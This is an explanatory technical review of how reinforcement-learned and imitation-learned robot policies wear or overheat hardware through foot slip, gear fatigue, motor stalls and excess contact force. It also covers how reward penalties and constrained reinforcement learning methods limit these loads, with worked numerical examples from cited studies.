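The floor and footwear add further uncertainty. With the same policy, the G1 was almost 20 dB louder in high heels on wood than in sneakers on a yoga mat, while the new penalty improved on the baseline by only 7.2 dB. A force simulated for one kind of contact may therefore be far from the real force on another.

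The quieter robots suggest that reducing these simulated or predicted quantities carries over to real walking. That is enough for a reward, which only compares one landing with another. A fixed force limit in constrained training also requires the force values to be accurate in newtons.

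## What is known about foot slip and wear?

There are few published measurements of the wear that learned policies cause or of how far real robots' feet slide.

The most direct sign of wear comes from *The Open Ant*, whose small robot gradually wore holes in its feet while learning to walk. It learned on the real hardware, with a reward based only on progress in the requested direction and no penalty on torque, joint speed or slip. The trial and error of learning may also have worn the feet faster than a finished gait would.

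*X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that can also drive on wheels. After extended use, a roll joint had about 50 arcminutes (0.8 degrees) of backlash, compared with about 5 arcminutes for its gearbox. Learned policies control the robot's walking, driving and changes of shape, but the paper does not separate their effect on backlash from that of ordinary use. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) reports up to 79 arcminutes in freshly printed actuators of another humanoid, so a backlash reading shows wear only if someone also measured the joint when it was new.

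### Why joint limits do not prevent slip

Foot slip is the sliding of a foot along the ground while it is in contact. A foot grips as long as the horizontal force on it stays within the friction limit:

horizontal force ≤ friction coefficient × normal force

In the contact model of *DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the normal force, which presses the foot and the ground together, limits how much horizontal force friction can supply. A foot that needs more than this limit starts to slide, and friction then resists the sliding with exactly the limiting force.

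A torque limit doesn't account for the friction coefficient or the normal force, so a foot can slip while the torque stays within the limit. Suppose a foot carries 75 newtons and stands 0.3 m directly below the hip. A hip torque of 9 newton-meters, less than half the estimated peak of the Go2's hip, pushes the foot backward with 30 newtons. The foot grips on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.6, where it can push with up to 45 newtons, but slides at a coefficient of 0.25, where it can push with only about 19. Just after landing and just before lift-off, when the foot carries little weight, an even smaller torque can make it slip.

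Joint speed doesn't reliably indicate foot slip either. If the robot's body moves at 1 m/s over a planted foot, the hip in this example turns at about 3.3 radians per second without any slip. If all the joints lock while the body keeps moving at that speed, the foot slides at 1 m/s even though every joint speed is zero.

### The usual slip penalty

*FT-WBC* (2026) uses a common form of the penalty:

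penalty = Σ contact × (horizontal foot speed)²

The sum is over the feet, and "contact" is 1 for a foot on the ground and 0 for a foot in the air. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses the speed without squaring it, and counts a foot as in contact if the largest force in the sensor's recent history exceeds 1.0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) ignores slips of up to 2 cm. Its reward also includes a term that stops the policy from avoiding slips simply by standing still.

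A slip penalty can be small compared with the task reward. In Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward function, a foot sliding at 0.1 m/s subtracts 0.1 points, while perfect speed tracking adds 5. Constrained training can instead set a fixed limit on the foot's speed during contact.

Kim and colleagues trained policies for a 45 kg quadruped with costs on joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in output, but no slip penalty. When the costs prescribed no gait or foot clearance, the robot moved its feet forward by either swinging or sliding them. The tests compared total cost and falls, so they don't show how much of the motion was sliding or whether the torques stayed within the motors' limits.

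*SATA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a simulated Go2. The policy outputs torques directly, and a model loosely based on muscles smooths them before they reach the joints. The robot learned to walk with the muscle model, but without it learned to shift its feet unevenly along the floor. The reward had no slip term in either case. The energy penalty of Fu and colleagues likewise reduced slip without measuring it. A policy trained without a slip penalty can therefore learn to slide its feet, but doesn't always do so.

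Slippery ground can make a robot's feet slip even when the policy lifts them properly. Kim and colleagues trained a trotting policy on simulated friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0, then tested it on a surface coated with boric acid, where the coefficient was about 0.25. When two feet each carry half the robot's weight, a foot on that surface can push sideways with about 55 newtons before it slides, compared with 88 at the lowest friction in training. During one pronounced slip, three feet slid and the body rolled and pitched more, but the robot recovered and kept walking.

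### How sliding wears a foot

Archard's law estimates how much material sliding removes:

worn volume = wear coefficient × load × sliding distance

The wear coefficient depends on the two materials and the condition of their surfaces. As an illustration, assume a coefficient of 0.01 mm³ per newton-meter for a rubber foot that slips 1 cm per step under a load of 75 newtons:

0.01 × 75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 mm³ per step

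If the foot takes 2,000 steps per kilometer, it loses 15 mm³ of rubber over that distance. Spread over a contact area of 3 cm², that is a depth of 0.05 mm per kilometer, or 5 mm per 100 km. Halving the slip distance would double the life of the sole.

The usual slip penalty uses squared slip speed and leaves out the load, so it doesn't measure wear. By Archard's law, a foot that slides 1 cm under 75 newtons wears as much as one that slides 10 cm under 7.5 newtons. If each slide takes a tenth of a second, the penalty is 100 times larger for the second foot. A penalty on normal force times slip speed would follow Archard's law more closely, and simulators already compute both quantities.

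Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, used a simplified version of Archard's law in training. They simulated an electric motor whose shaft wore in proportion to its speed. At full voltage, the shaft reached its wear limit after 3.4 seconds. The reward penalized the gap between the predicted remaining life and a target, and the learned controller made the shaft last about 9 seconds.

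In this model, the shaft can last that long only if its average speed falls to about 38% of the original. The reward did not require the motor to do any particular amount of work, so the experiment shows that a controller can learn to meet a target life, but not that it can do so while completing a task.

### How repeated loads break a part

Parts such as gear teeth can also fail from fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack the material. Miner's rule adds up the damage, as Wu, Kuo and colleagues explain in *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025):

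damage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of load cycles at one stress level, and N₁ is the number that would break the part if every cycle were at that level. The rule predicts failure when the damage reaches 1.

Suppose a gear can survive 1,000,000 ordinary strides or 10,000 hard landings. In an hour, the robot takes 3,600 ordinary strides and makes 36 hard landings:

3,600 / 1,000,000 + 36 / 10,000 = 0.0036 + 0.0036 = 0.0072

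The gear should last about 139 hours. The hard landings make up 1% of the cycles but cause half the damage, so the gear would last twice as long without them.

The number of cycles a part survives, N, often falls steeply with stress. Wu and colleagues model this with Basquin's law, N = a / stressᵇ, where a and b depend on the material. If b is 5, doubling the stress uses up the part's life 32 times as fast. A squared-torque penalty only quadruples when torque doubles, so it underweights the peaks that cause most of the fatigue damage.

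### What gear tests and calculations show

*MOBIUS* (2025) estimates gear life for a robot that can walk on two legs, crawl and climb. It uses a formula from the American Gear Manufacturers Association (AGMA), in which the bending stress in a tooth rises with the force on it and falls with the size of the tooth. Correction factors account for details such as how evenly the load spreads. At the walking robot's peak torque of 2.5 newton-meters, the formula gives a stress of 496 megapascals. Fatigue data for the steel give a life of about 280,000 cycles at that stress.

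A gear tooth that meets that peak once a second would last about 78 hours. The designers also added bearings to reduce sideways loads on the gears, and this prevented failures they had seen in experiments. Checking joint torque against a limit would not detect those sideways loads.

*BiPathCPG* (2026) reports bench tests of a new gearbox and a conventional one, without a learned policy. Each gearbox swung a 1 kg weight back and forth on an arm. At peak torques of about 8 newton-meters, both ran for 12 hours, or about 13,000 cycles, with negligible wear. With a longer arm and peaks of about 28 newton-meters, the new gearbox stripped a gear after 45 minutes, or about 900 cycles, and the conventional one failed after 37 minutes. Raising the peak torque by a factor of 3.5 shortened the new gearbox's life by a factor of at least 14.

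Gravity accounted for about 11 of the 28 newton-meters. The rest came from the arm's inertia when it reversed direction. A policy that reverses the joints more gently could therefore extend gear life while carrying the same load.

### A fatigue state with a short memory

Li and colleagues gave their SATA policy a "fatigue" value for each motor, inspired by tired muscles. It changes at every control step:

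new fatigue = (old fatigue + abs(torque) × time step) × decay factor

The policy receives these values as inputs, and its reward includes a penalty that grows with fatigue multiplied by torque. The reward also penalizes joint acceleration and joint positions outside their range. Li and colleagues argue that the fatigue value discourages long periods of high load, which could cause excessive wear.

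Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, reuse the formula for a quadruped and a six-legged robot, with a decay factor of 0.95. The memory of the fatigue value is then roughly:

1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 control steps

At the 5-millisecond time step listed with the rewards, a burst of torque loses 64% of its effect on the fatigue value after 20 steps, or a tenth of a second, and more than 99.99% after one second. Under a constant torque of 10 newton-meters, the fatigue value levels off at 0.95 newton-meter-seconds in about half a second. It would be the same after an hour of walking as after a thousand hours, whereas real wear keeps growing. Even a one-hour memory would require a decay factor of about 0.9999986 per step.

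The fatigue value can still lead a policy to spread load among the legs over a fraction of a stride, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues' simulated robot tended to stand on three legs without the muscle model, but that test removed the torque smoothing as well as the fatigue value. Liao and colleagues found that policies trained with a standard algorithm tended to use their legs unevenly, apparently with the same fatigue penalty. Their own training method, which gradually expands the range of torques the policy can use, produced more regular gaits. In simulation, the torques they plotted for this method stayed within about half the limit.

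Neither team measured wear. The SATA robot also sagged as it walked with a 5 kg payload, and its lower legs often touched the ground, which Li and colleagues warn could damage them.

### Training a robot to make its tools last

Wu and colleagues used predicted fatigue damage as a reward. They trained a robot arm to push a 2 kg cylinder across carpet and to open a door with 3D-printed tools. The baseline policy's reward covered only the task, so it had no penalized limits to keep.

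After each simulated attempt, a program divided the tool into small elements and calculated the stress in each one over time. It then counted the stress cycles and added up the damage with Miner's rule. The most damaged element determined the tool's remaining life:

remaining life = 1 / damage − 1

If one attempt causes damage of 0.001, for example, the tool should survive 999 more. A longer predicted life increased the reward only if the robot had completed the task, because the policy could otherwise have earned more reward by not using the tool.

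In simulation, the resulting policies made the tools last 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as the baseline when pushing, and 4.61 to 6.49 times as long when opening the door. Wu and colleagues then repeated the tasks on a real arm until the tools broke, with small notches in the tools to speed up failure. The table gives the average number of completed tasks over three trials:

| Task | Baseline | Trained for tool life |
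|---|---|---|
| Pushing, first tool | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, second tool | 281 | More than 900 |
| Door, first tool | 611 | More than 1,900 |
| Door, second tool | 522 | 824 |

In the two cases marked "more than", the tool had not broken when the test ended. The robot made each tool last longer by using stronger parts of it, and in simulation it pushed the cylinder almost as accurately as before.

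Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to minimize torque at the end of the arm. In simulation, it somewhat extended the life of three of the four tools but did poorly on the fourth. Low torque was an unreliable proxy for low damage because some contact points that needed little torque put high stress on a weak part of the tool.

The same approach would be harder to apply to a walking robot's own gears because it would need a stress model of each gear and accurate impact forces. Fatigue calculations magnify errors in those forces. If b is 5, underestimating the stress by 10% makes the predicted life about 70% too long. Computing time is another obstacle. Wu and colleagues trained each pushing policy on 50,000 steps in total (2,500 attempts of 20 steps), while Rudin and colleagues collected about 98,000 steps for each update of their walking policy.

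## What happens in robot arms and hands?

A robot arm or hand can overheat while holding still. A gripper squeezing a cup and an arm holding up a bag both need steady torque, so their motors draw current for as long as the hold lasts. Joint speed is zero and every joint stays within its range, so penalties on joint velocity and position limits have no effect. In a walking robot, the load on each leg drops for part of every stride.

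Many arms and hands use the same PD control as walking robots, so a policy can make a finger squeeze an object by setting a target angle that would put the finger slightly inside it. A position-controlled gripper needs this gap between target and actual angle to hold anything, so a designer can't simply use a penalty to eliminate the gap.

The danger of a steady hold depends on how close the current comes to the motor's maximum. In *LEAP Hand* (Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak, 2023), a 2 kg weight hung from one fingertip of a robot hand for an hour. The current in the top motor leveled off at 250 milliamperes, out of a maximum of 600, and the motors stayed cool. Joule heating scales with the square of the current, so it was only about 17% of its peak.

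The motors in a low-cost robot's arms have less spare torque. *Nori A3* (Li, 2026) describes a two-armed robot on wheels that costs $1,688. Each arm reaches 55 cm and can carry 1.5 kg. Holding that load at full horizontal reach puts about 8.1 newton-meters of torque on the shoulder, not counting the arm's own weight. The shoulder motor stalls at 9.3 newton-meters. At 8.1, it would generate about 75% of the heat it produces when stalled.

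### How a low-cost servo burns out

Nori A3 uses servos, small units that combine a motor, gears and a position controller. Li describes how they typically fail:

1. The servo receives a target it can't reach, either outside the joint's range or behind an obstacle.
2. The controller's output grows because it includes an integral term, which adds up the position error over time.
3. The motor draws its stall current, the current it takes when it is powered but can't turn.
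4. The windings heat up until the motor is damaged.

The integral term normally corrects small lasting errors, such as an arm sagging under a load. When something blocks the joint, the error remains and the term keeps growing. Suppose the term adds 10 newton-meters per second for each radian of error. An error of 0.1 radians adds 1 newton-meter every second, so Nori A3's gripper servo, which stalls at about 2.9 newton-meters, reaches its maximum in about three seconds. Without the integral term, the torque would stay constant.

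A stalled joint can stay within all the usual limits. Its speed is zero, an obstacle can stop it well inside its range, and its torque is at the motor's maximum but can't exceed it. A squared-torque penalty could discourage stalls during training, but only if the simulator included both the obstacle and the servo's integral term.

Li's defenses interrupt this sequence at several points. The software restricts every target to the joint's calibrated range, so a policy can't drive a joint into its end stop. The standard version of LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library, did not apply this restriction to joints commanded in degrees.

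The software detects stalls caused by obstacles by checking whether a joint's current stays high while its position doesn't change over 15 control cycles. A stalled gripper switches to a lower torque that still holds the object. Other joints try once more at full torque, then switch to a lower torque until they receive a new target. As a backup, each servo stores its own current and torque limits.

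A motor can also overheat without stalling if it carries a heavy load for too long. The software therefore gives warnings as a motor approaches 59 °C and, at that temperature, switches off every motor on the shared cable. Each servo also has its own cutoff, which switches off only that motor at 60 °C.

Switching off only the hot motor would leave nearby motors heating the same structure, and they might have to work harder to hold up the arm. Switching off all the motors stops the heating, but the arm can no longer actively hold its load.

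Li states that these protections eliminate burnt-out motors but gives no measurements, and leaves statistics on how often they activate to future work. The protections work with any policy because they don't depend on how it was trained. Like the thermal shutdown in a legged robot, they may save the motor but still interrupt the task.

### Reported cases of overheating

Repeated motion can overheat a robot hand even when it carries almost nothing. Shaw and colleagues strapped a 25 g toy to a finger of an Allegro Hand, a four-fingered hand with motors in its joints, and commanded one joint to move up and down five times a second. After 15 minutes the finger began to miss its positions, and it later failed to move on one grasp in three. They ruled out a faulty position sensor and attributed the failure to overheating. The robot hand they had designed themselves kept working for the full hour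 of the test. A fixed script controlled both hands, so the test shows a weakness of the hardware, not of a learned policy.

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning to turn a cube in an Allegro Hand. The reward penalized large actions, rapid changes in joint targets and joint speed, but not torque. A filter also smoothed the policy's output:

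new target = 0.1 × policy's output + 0.9 × previous target

At 30 steps a second, the target takes about a third of a second to make most of a change. Handa and colleagues describe the resulting policies as "very gentle", yet the ribbon cables between the finger joints sometimes broke or burned, and in one run smoke came out of the hand. The team rested the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. Bending and heat from the current can both damage a cable, and the reward measured neither. The team says it ran no rigorous experiments on these hardware problems.

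The leg joints of a Unitree Go2 carrying an arm tended to overheat within 10 to 30 minutes, depending on posture. The reward penalized joint torque, joint positions near their limits and uneven weight on the four feet. With a larger torque penalty, the robot could run for up to 30 minutes, but no side-by-side comparison was reported.

The same robot often overheated while pushing a 4.5 kg kettlebell across the floor. When friction held the kettlebell in place, the robot pushed harder until the kettlebell slid. The policy had not been trained on this kind of load, because the training simulation included no external forces.

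Motor heating also interrupted a Digit humanoid in a simplified box-stacking test in *Humanoid Hanoi* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The robot stacked three boxes five times in a row but needed a reset during the sixth attempt. None of the nine failures in the 15 main trials came from heat.

The rewards for picking up a box and for walking both included torque. In the pickup reward, the torque term was:

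0.05 × exp(−0.05 × average torque as a fraction of the maximum)

Running every motor at full torque instead of none would lower the torque term by only about 0.002 points, while the term for correct body height can add up to 0.5, so the torque term was too weak to have much influence. Kim and colleagues do not say which motor overheated, so it is unclear whether a stronger term would have helped.

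These cases show overheating or heat damage, but they don't show that every joint stayed within its torque limit at the time. They therefore only partly fit the pattern of a policy that keeps its penalized limits but stresses the hardware in other ways.

### Pressing too hard

An arm can press too hard while its joint torques are far below their limits. A push adds torque to a joint equal to the force times its distance from the joint, so a 20-newton push at half a meter adds 10 newton-meters. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety checks for simulated robot arms, uses a joint-torque limit of 87 newton-meters, which alone would allow pushes many times stronger than that.

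Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained policies in simulation to assemble small parts with a Franka Panda arm. The tasks were inserting an 8 mm peg, meshing a gear and threading a nut. The estimated position of the fixed part could be off by up to 5 mm, so the robot had to search by touch. It received an estimate of the contact force and a maximum force, and the reward included this penalty:

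penalty = β × max(0, contact force − maximum force)

The maximum force varied during training so that an operator could later change it without retraining. Friction also varied, as did the controller's stiffness, which determines how hard the arm pushes when it can't reach its target. At a stiffness of 600 newtons per meter, the arm pushes with 12 newtons when its target is 2 cm beyond a surface.

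Each table entry covers 45 trials on the real arm and gives the success rate, then the average peak force. IndustReal is an earlier method whose policies don't sense force. The middle column shows FORGE trained without the force penalty, at the higher of two stiffness settings.

| Task | IndustReal | FORGE without force penalty | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 82%, 21.2 N | 71%, 16.6 N | 84%, 12.8 N |
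| Gear | 87%, 20.5 N | 73%, 15.7 N | 98%, 15.1 N |
| Nut | 36%, 22.3 N | Nut always slipped | 69%, 14.5 N |

On the peg task, IndustReal and FORGE succeeded about equally often, but FORGE's peak force was 40% lower. On the gear task, the penalty barely changed the peak force but was associated with a much higher success rate.

A softer controller also reduces force. At the lower stiffness, FORGE without the penalty had peak forces of 11.9 newtons on the peg and 11.0 on the gear, both below those of the full method. But it succeeded in 64% of peg trials and 82% of gear trials, compared with 84% and 98% for the full method. The penalty's main benefit was therefore a better combination of force and success.

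The controller could command at most about 20 newtons, so the pushing itself used only a small part of the arm's torque range. Noseworthy and colleagues worried mainly about parts slipping or being damaged. They mention other training methods that set limits as high as 40 newtons to prevent damage, so the forces in the table may have been harmless to the arm.

One force limit may not suit a whole task. To fasten a snap-fit buckle, a robot needed a light touch to align it and then 15 newtons to close it. Noseworthy and colleagues started with a limit of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 after each attempt that the policy judged unsuccessful. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the limit was 17.5 newtons. With a high limit from the start and more varied starting positions, only six of ten trials succeeded, because the part slipped in the gripper.

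### Counting force as part of success

Some evaluations count a completed task as a success only if the robot also kept its forces low. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines a force-constrained success rate, under which a trial fails if the force exceeds a safe value for a set number of consecutive readings. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) uses such a rule in simulation and stops a trial after three consecutive readings above 30 newtons. Requiring several readings filters out sensor noise, but it can miss a real impact that lasts only one or two readings.

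A low force reading can mean that a robot hand is grasping an object gently or that its fingers aren't touching it. *ReForce* (2026) therefore measures both force and contact when a hand grasps a paper cup or uses tongs. Its learned controller had the highest rate of force-safe success with the cup. With the tongs, it exceeded the force limit in four trials, and a conventional controller that yields to measured force did better.

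### Policies learned from demonstrations

Many robot arms learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A person guides the arm through a task, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, usually learn this way too.

Pure imitation learning uses no penalties, so the policy has no penalized limits to keep. How much it stresses the hardware depends on how hard the demonstrator worked the robot, whether the policy can sense force or heat, and what the low-level controller allows.

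In *RoboPanoptes* (Xu, Bauer and Song, 2025), a snake-like robot with nine small motors and 21 cameras learned from 147 demonstrations to open a box. Some motors overheated and shut down after rapid movements, which left the lid partly closed. The robot still opened the box in 17 of 18 test runs, so heat caused at most one failure in those tests. The policy received camera images and joint angles but no motor temperatures, so it could not directly detect that a motor was getting hot.

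A policy can unintentionally learn how hard to push from its demonstrations. Xu and colleagues had an operator move a copy of the robot by hand and recorded the copy's joint angles as the targets to imitate. When an operator guides such a robot against a surface, the recorded target lies beyond the surface, and the distance between them determines how hard the robot pushes. If the policy gets the surface's position wrong by a centimeter, the robot will press harder than it did in the demonstration or lose contact, even if it reproduces the motion almost perfectly.

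Many imitation policies also plan a short sequence of actions and carry it out without checking the sensors. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks*, Shukla, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) warn that if a tool hits a hard spot during such a sequence, the force can rise until something breaks. A robot that plans five times a second can't react for up to 200 milliseconds. A target moving at 10 cm/s travels 2 cm in that time, which adds 12 newtons at a stiffness of 600 newtons per meter. Shukla and colleagues use a second, faster network to adjust the motion 60 times a second based on measured force.

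In *CompVLA* (2026), VLA models that output only positions sometimes pressed so hard while erasing a whiteboard that they triggered the arm's built-in safety stop. The proposed model, which also controls how much the arm yields, succeeded in 67.1% of trials on three contact tasks, 12.7 percentage points more than the best alternative.

*ForceDelta-VLA* (2026) adds force-based corrections to a VLA model's actions. Its average success rate on nine tasks was 82.2%, compared with 54.4% for an earlier force-sensing model, and its average peak force was about 26% (just over 4 newtons) lower. The force figures cover only successful trials, so they leave out failures, in which the robot may have pressed hardest.

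Sensing force also helps a policy back away from obstacles. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) counts how often a robot moved less than half a centimeter after a large contact force. The policy without force sensing failed to react 412 times, and the force-sensing policy 22 times. But the policy without force sensing also took longer on the task, so it had more chances to fail to react.

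High success rates can hide such problems. Fan and colleagues checked simulated runs against limits on contact force, joint torque, tilting of held objects and movement of nearby objects, among others. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In a kitchen simulation, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one. These percentages combine all the limits, so they don't show how often a robot pressed too hard while keeping its joint torques within bounds.

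Force can also guide a policy after imitation training, without changing the policy itself. The method in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) samples several possible actions and picks the one whose predicted force is closest to a target. This raised success on all four tasks tested, though some grasps were still too strong.

Fan and colleagues instead trained a VLA model further using labels for safe and unsafe runs. This raised its share of safe runs on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed imitation learning with reinforcement learning to improve both task success and force safety. On the Contour task, the share of force readings above 60 newtons fell by a factor of 46.

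## Can constrained reinforcement learning catch these quantities?

Constrained reinforcement learning can keep a hardware load below a limit, but only if an engineer specifies that load as a constraint and the simulator computes it accurately. Measurements on real robots provide evidence that limits on joint torque, joint speed and motor power hold. Several teams have also limited foot force or foot slip during training, but they offer little evidence that those limits hold on real robots.

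### Limits instead of weights

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds limits to the ordinary training problem. The policy should collect as much reward as possible while the expected total of each cost stays at or below a threshold:

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d, for each cost

E stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The values c₀, c₁ and so on are one cost at successive steps, for example the speed of a foot while it touches the ground. Engineers usually choose a limit D for the average step and convert it into a threshold for the discounted total:

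d = D / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, a limit of 0.2 m/s on average slip speed becomes a threshold of 20.

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the engineer set a slip limit in physical units, and the algorithm adjusts how strongly to discourage slip. With an ordinary penalty, the engineer has to choose a weight and train a policy to find out how much slip it allows. But the constraint's limit applies to an average over time and many runs, so it doesn't rule out individual slips or hard landings.

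### How algorithms enforce a limit

A Lagrangian method gives each constraint a multiplier, λ, which works like a penalty weight that changes during training:

objective = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (expected cost − d))

λ grows with every update while the cost is above its threshold, so the policy gains more by lowering the cost, and λ shrinks once the cost is below the threshold. If a robot uses 100 joules per run against a limit of 60, and the step size is 0.001, λ rises by 0.04 per update.

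An interior-point method instead adds a logarithmic barrier to the expected reward:

barrier = log(d − expected cost) / t

The barrier falls steeply as the cost approaches the threshold, and the setting t controls how suddenly. With t at 100, the slope is 1 when the cost is a hundredth of a unit below the threshold but only 0.01 when it is one unit below, so the barrier has little effect on a policy that easily meets the limit.

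Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) subtracts a fixed weight times the excess:

penalty = κ × max(0, expected cost − d)

This is zero below the threshold, so nothing pushes the policy to keep a margin. The weight κ also requires some of the tuning that constraints are meant to avoid.

### Eleven limits on seven robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used a barrier method to train walking policies for six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas. The reward had only three terms: one for following the speed command, one penalizing squared torque and one penalizing abrupt changes in the target angles. Eleven constraints covered the remaining requirements.

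Six of the constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint exceeding its torque limit. The other five limit an average. Slip belongs to the averages because a foot on slippery ground can't always stay still. The table gives the limits for Raibo, a quadruped built for rough terrain, with the results in simulation and on the real robot:

| Constrained quantity | Limit | Simulation | Real robot |
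|---|---|---|---|
| Share of joints outside their angle range | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Share of joints above their speed limit | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of joints above their torque limit | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Time with body parts other than the feet in contact | 2.5% | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Time with the body too low or too tilted | 2.5% | 0.9% | Not reported |
| Share of feet out of step with the prescribed gait | 25% | 16% | Not reported |
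| Body motion in directions not commanded | 0.35 | 0.32 | Not reported |
| Average foot speed during contact | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s | Not reported |
| Average foot clearance | At least 7 cm | 11 cm | Not reported |
| Average height of the highest foot | 11 cm | 9 cm | Not reported |
| Left-right asymmetry of the policy | 0.1 | 0.07 | Not reported |

The real-robot figures come from about 25 minutes of outdoor walking. Kim and colleagues checked only the quantities that the robot's sensors measure directly, so the slip limit remains unconfirmed outside simulation. They set no limits on foot force or motor temperature.

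A randomly initialized policy usually breaks several limits at once, and the barrier is undefined there because it would need the logarithm of a negative number. Kim and colleagues therefore loosen each threshold when necessary:

temporary threshold = max(d, current cost + 0.02 × d)

If the final threshold is 20 and the policy's current cost is 50, the temporary threshold is 50.4. The barrier pushes the cost down, and the threshold drops with it until it reaches 20.

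The robots ranged from 11 to 135 kg. Torque was the only reward weight that changed between robots, though some limits that depend on body size also changed. Every robot met all its limits in simulation. While touching the ground, the quadrupeds' feet averaged 0.10 to 0.15 m/s, and Atlas's feet averaged 0.35 m/s, under a looser limit of 0.5 m/s.

A policy that meets the slip limit can still wear down the robot's feet. At 0.15 m/s, a foot that touches the ground for a quarter of a second slides almost 4 cm, about four times as far as the rubber foot in the earlier wear example. Fast contacts just after touchdown and before lift-off may account for much of that average speed, so the actual sliding distance could be shorter.

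The torque constraint also allows more than its 2.5% limit suggests, because that limit applies to the average across twelve joints. One joint could exceed its torque limit 30% of the time if the other eleven never exceeded theirs. Raibo's measured average was 0.2%, so no single joint could have exceeded its limit more than 2.4% of the time.

The barrier left a wider margin than P3O. In simulation, the P3O policy ended exactly at the limits for slip and joint angles. The P3O policy also earned slightly less reward, because the barrier keeps discouraging slip after the policy has met the limit. The barrier needs a sensible value of t, though one setting worked for all seven robots. When t was ten times larger, slip rose to its limit and unwanted body motion exceeded its limit. Reducing t by a factor of ten kept the margins large, but the policy followed speed commands less well.

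### Cutting off future rewards

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, found a simpler way to enforce limits. CaT stands for "constraints as terminations". When a simulated robot breaks a limit, the algorithm scales down the reward for that step and every later one, as if the run had ended with some probability δ:

δ = largest value, over all constraints, of p × min(1, excess / recent largest excess)

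The excess is how far the robot exceeds the limit, and p is the highest termination probability for that constraint. Suppose a joint produces 3.6 newton-meters against a limit of 3, the largest recent excess is 1.2, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. If the same violation continues for ten steps, about a quarter of that reward is left. The simulation keeps running, so the policy can learn to recover.

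The experiments used Solo-12, a light quadruped with weak motors. Foot forces above 50 newtons and collisions of the knees or body were hard constraints (p = 1). Joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in output were soft constraints, with p rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When every constraint was hard, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained policy always breaks some limit and so receives no useful reward.

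Even a hard limit on foot force can be enforced weakly. If the recent largest excess is 100 newtons, a landing at 55 newtons gives a δ of only 0.05. One extreme contact in the simulator can therefore weaken the response to ordinary violations. Later work on the same robot reduced this effect by taking the square root of each excess, which would raise δ here to about 0.22.

On flat ground in simulation, the CaT policy exceeded the torque limit at one or more joints 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for N-P3O, the team's own version of P3O. CaT also collected about 15% more reward. The P3O policy that Kim and colleagues trained for Raibo almost never exceeded its torque limit, so N-P3O's weak result may be partly due to the team's version or the short training.

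Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran the real robot over stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform. Torque exceeded the limit 0.5% of the time on average, and 1.1% on the platform. In another version, they also made speed tracking a constraint. This version got over the obstacles in 91% of attempts, compared with 79% for the first, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

These measurements support the torque limit well. The paper gives no foot forces from the real robot, so it is unknown whether its landings stayed below 50 newtons.

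### Limits on foot force and slip

Foot force suits constrained training because a simulator can't simply clip it the way it can clip torque. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) makes this distinction and uses CaT-style terminations for limits that depend on the robot's behavior.

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, applied CaT to Bolt, a small two-legged robot with point feet and no arms. Their constraints included limits on foot force and on joint torque, speed and acceleration, but not on slip. On the real robot, they estimated the ground force from joint motion and torque. They report a mean of 90% of the robot's weight, with a spread of 6.2 percentage points, and conclude that the robot kept the force limit in practice.

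The mean force can't show how hard Bolt's feet land. During steady walking, the total upward force must average the robot's weight, or the robot would rise or sink. If Bolt has 1.11 feet on the ground on average, the mean force per supporting foot is 90% of its weight whether it steps softly or stamps. The peak force just after touchdown would be a better test. Bolt also made more than 50 jumps in a row under a separately trained policy, but Roux and colleagues give no landing forces for them.

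*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also sets a maximum foot impact force, both to prevent leg damage that would trigger an emergency stop and to keep the robot from bouncing dangerously high in the Moon's weak gravity. The training is designed to prevent every collision but allows brief violations of the speed limit.

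*LoComposition* (2026) describes a quadruped policy with a foot-force limit of 300 newtons and the highest possible termination probability. Softer limits discourage the robot from working close to its actuator and posture limits. The main results cover how often the robot broke these softer limits, not the foot-force limit, so they don't show how hard it landed.

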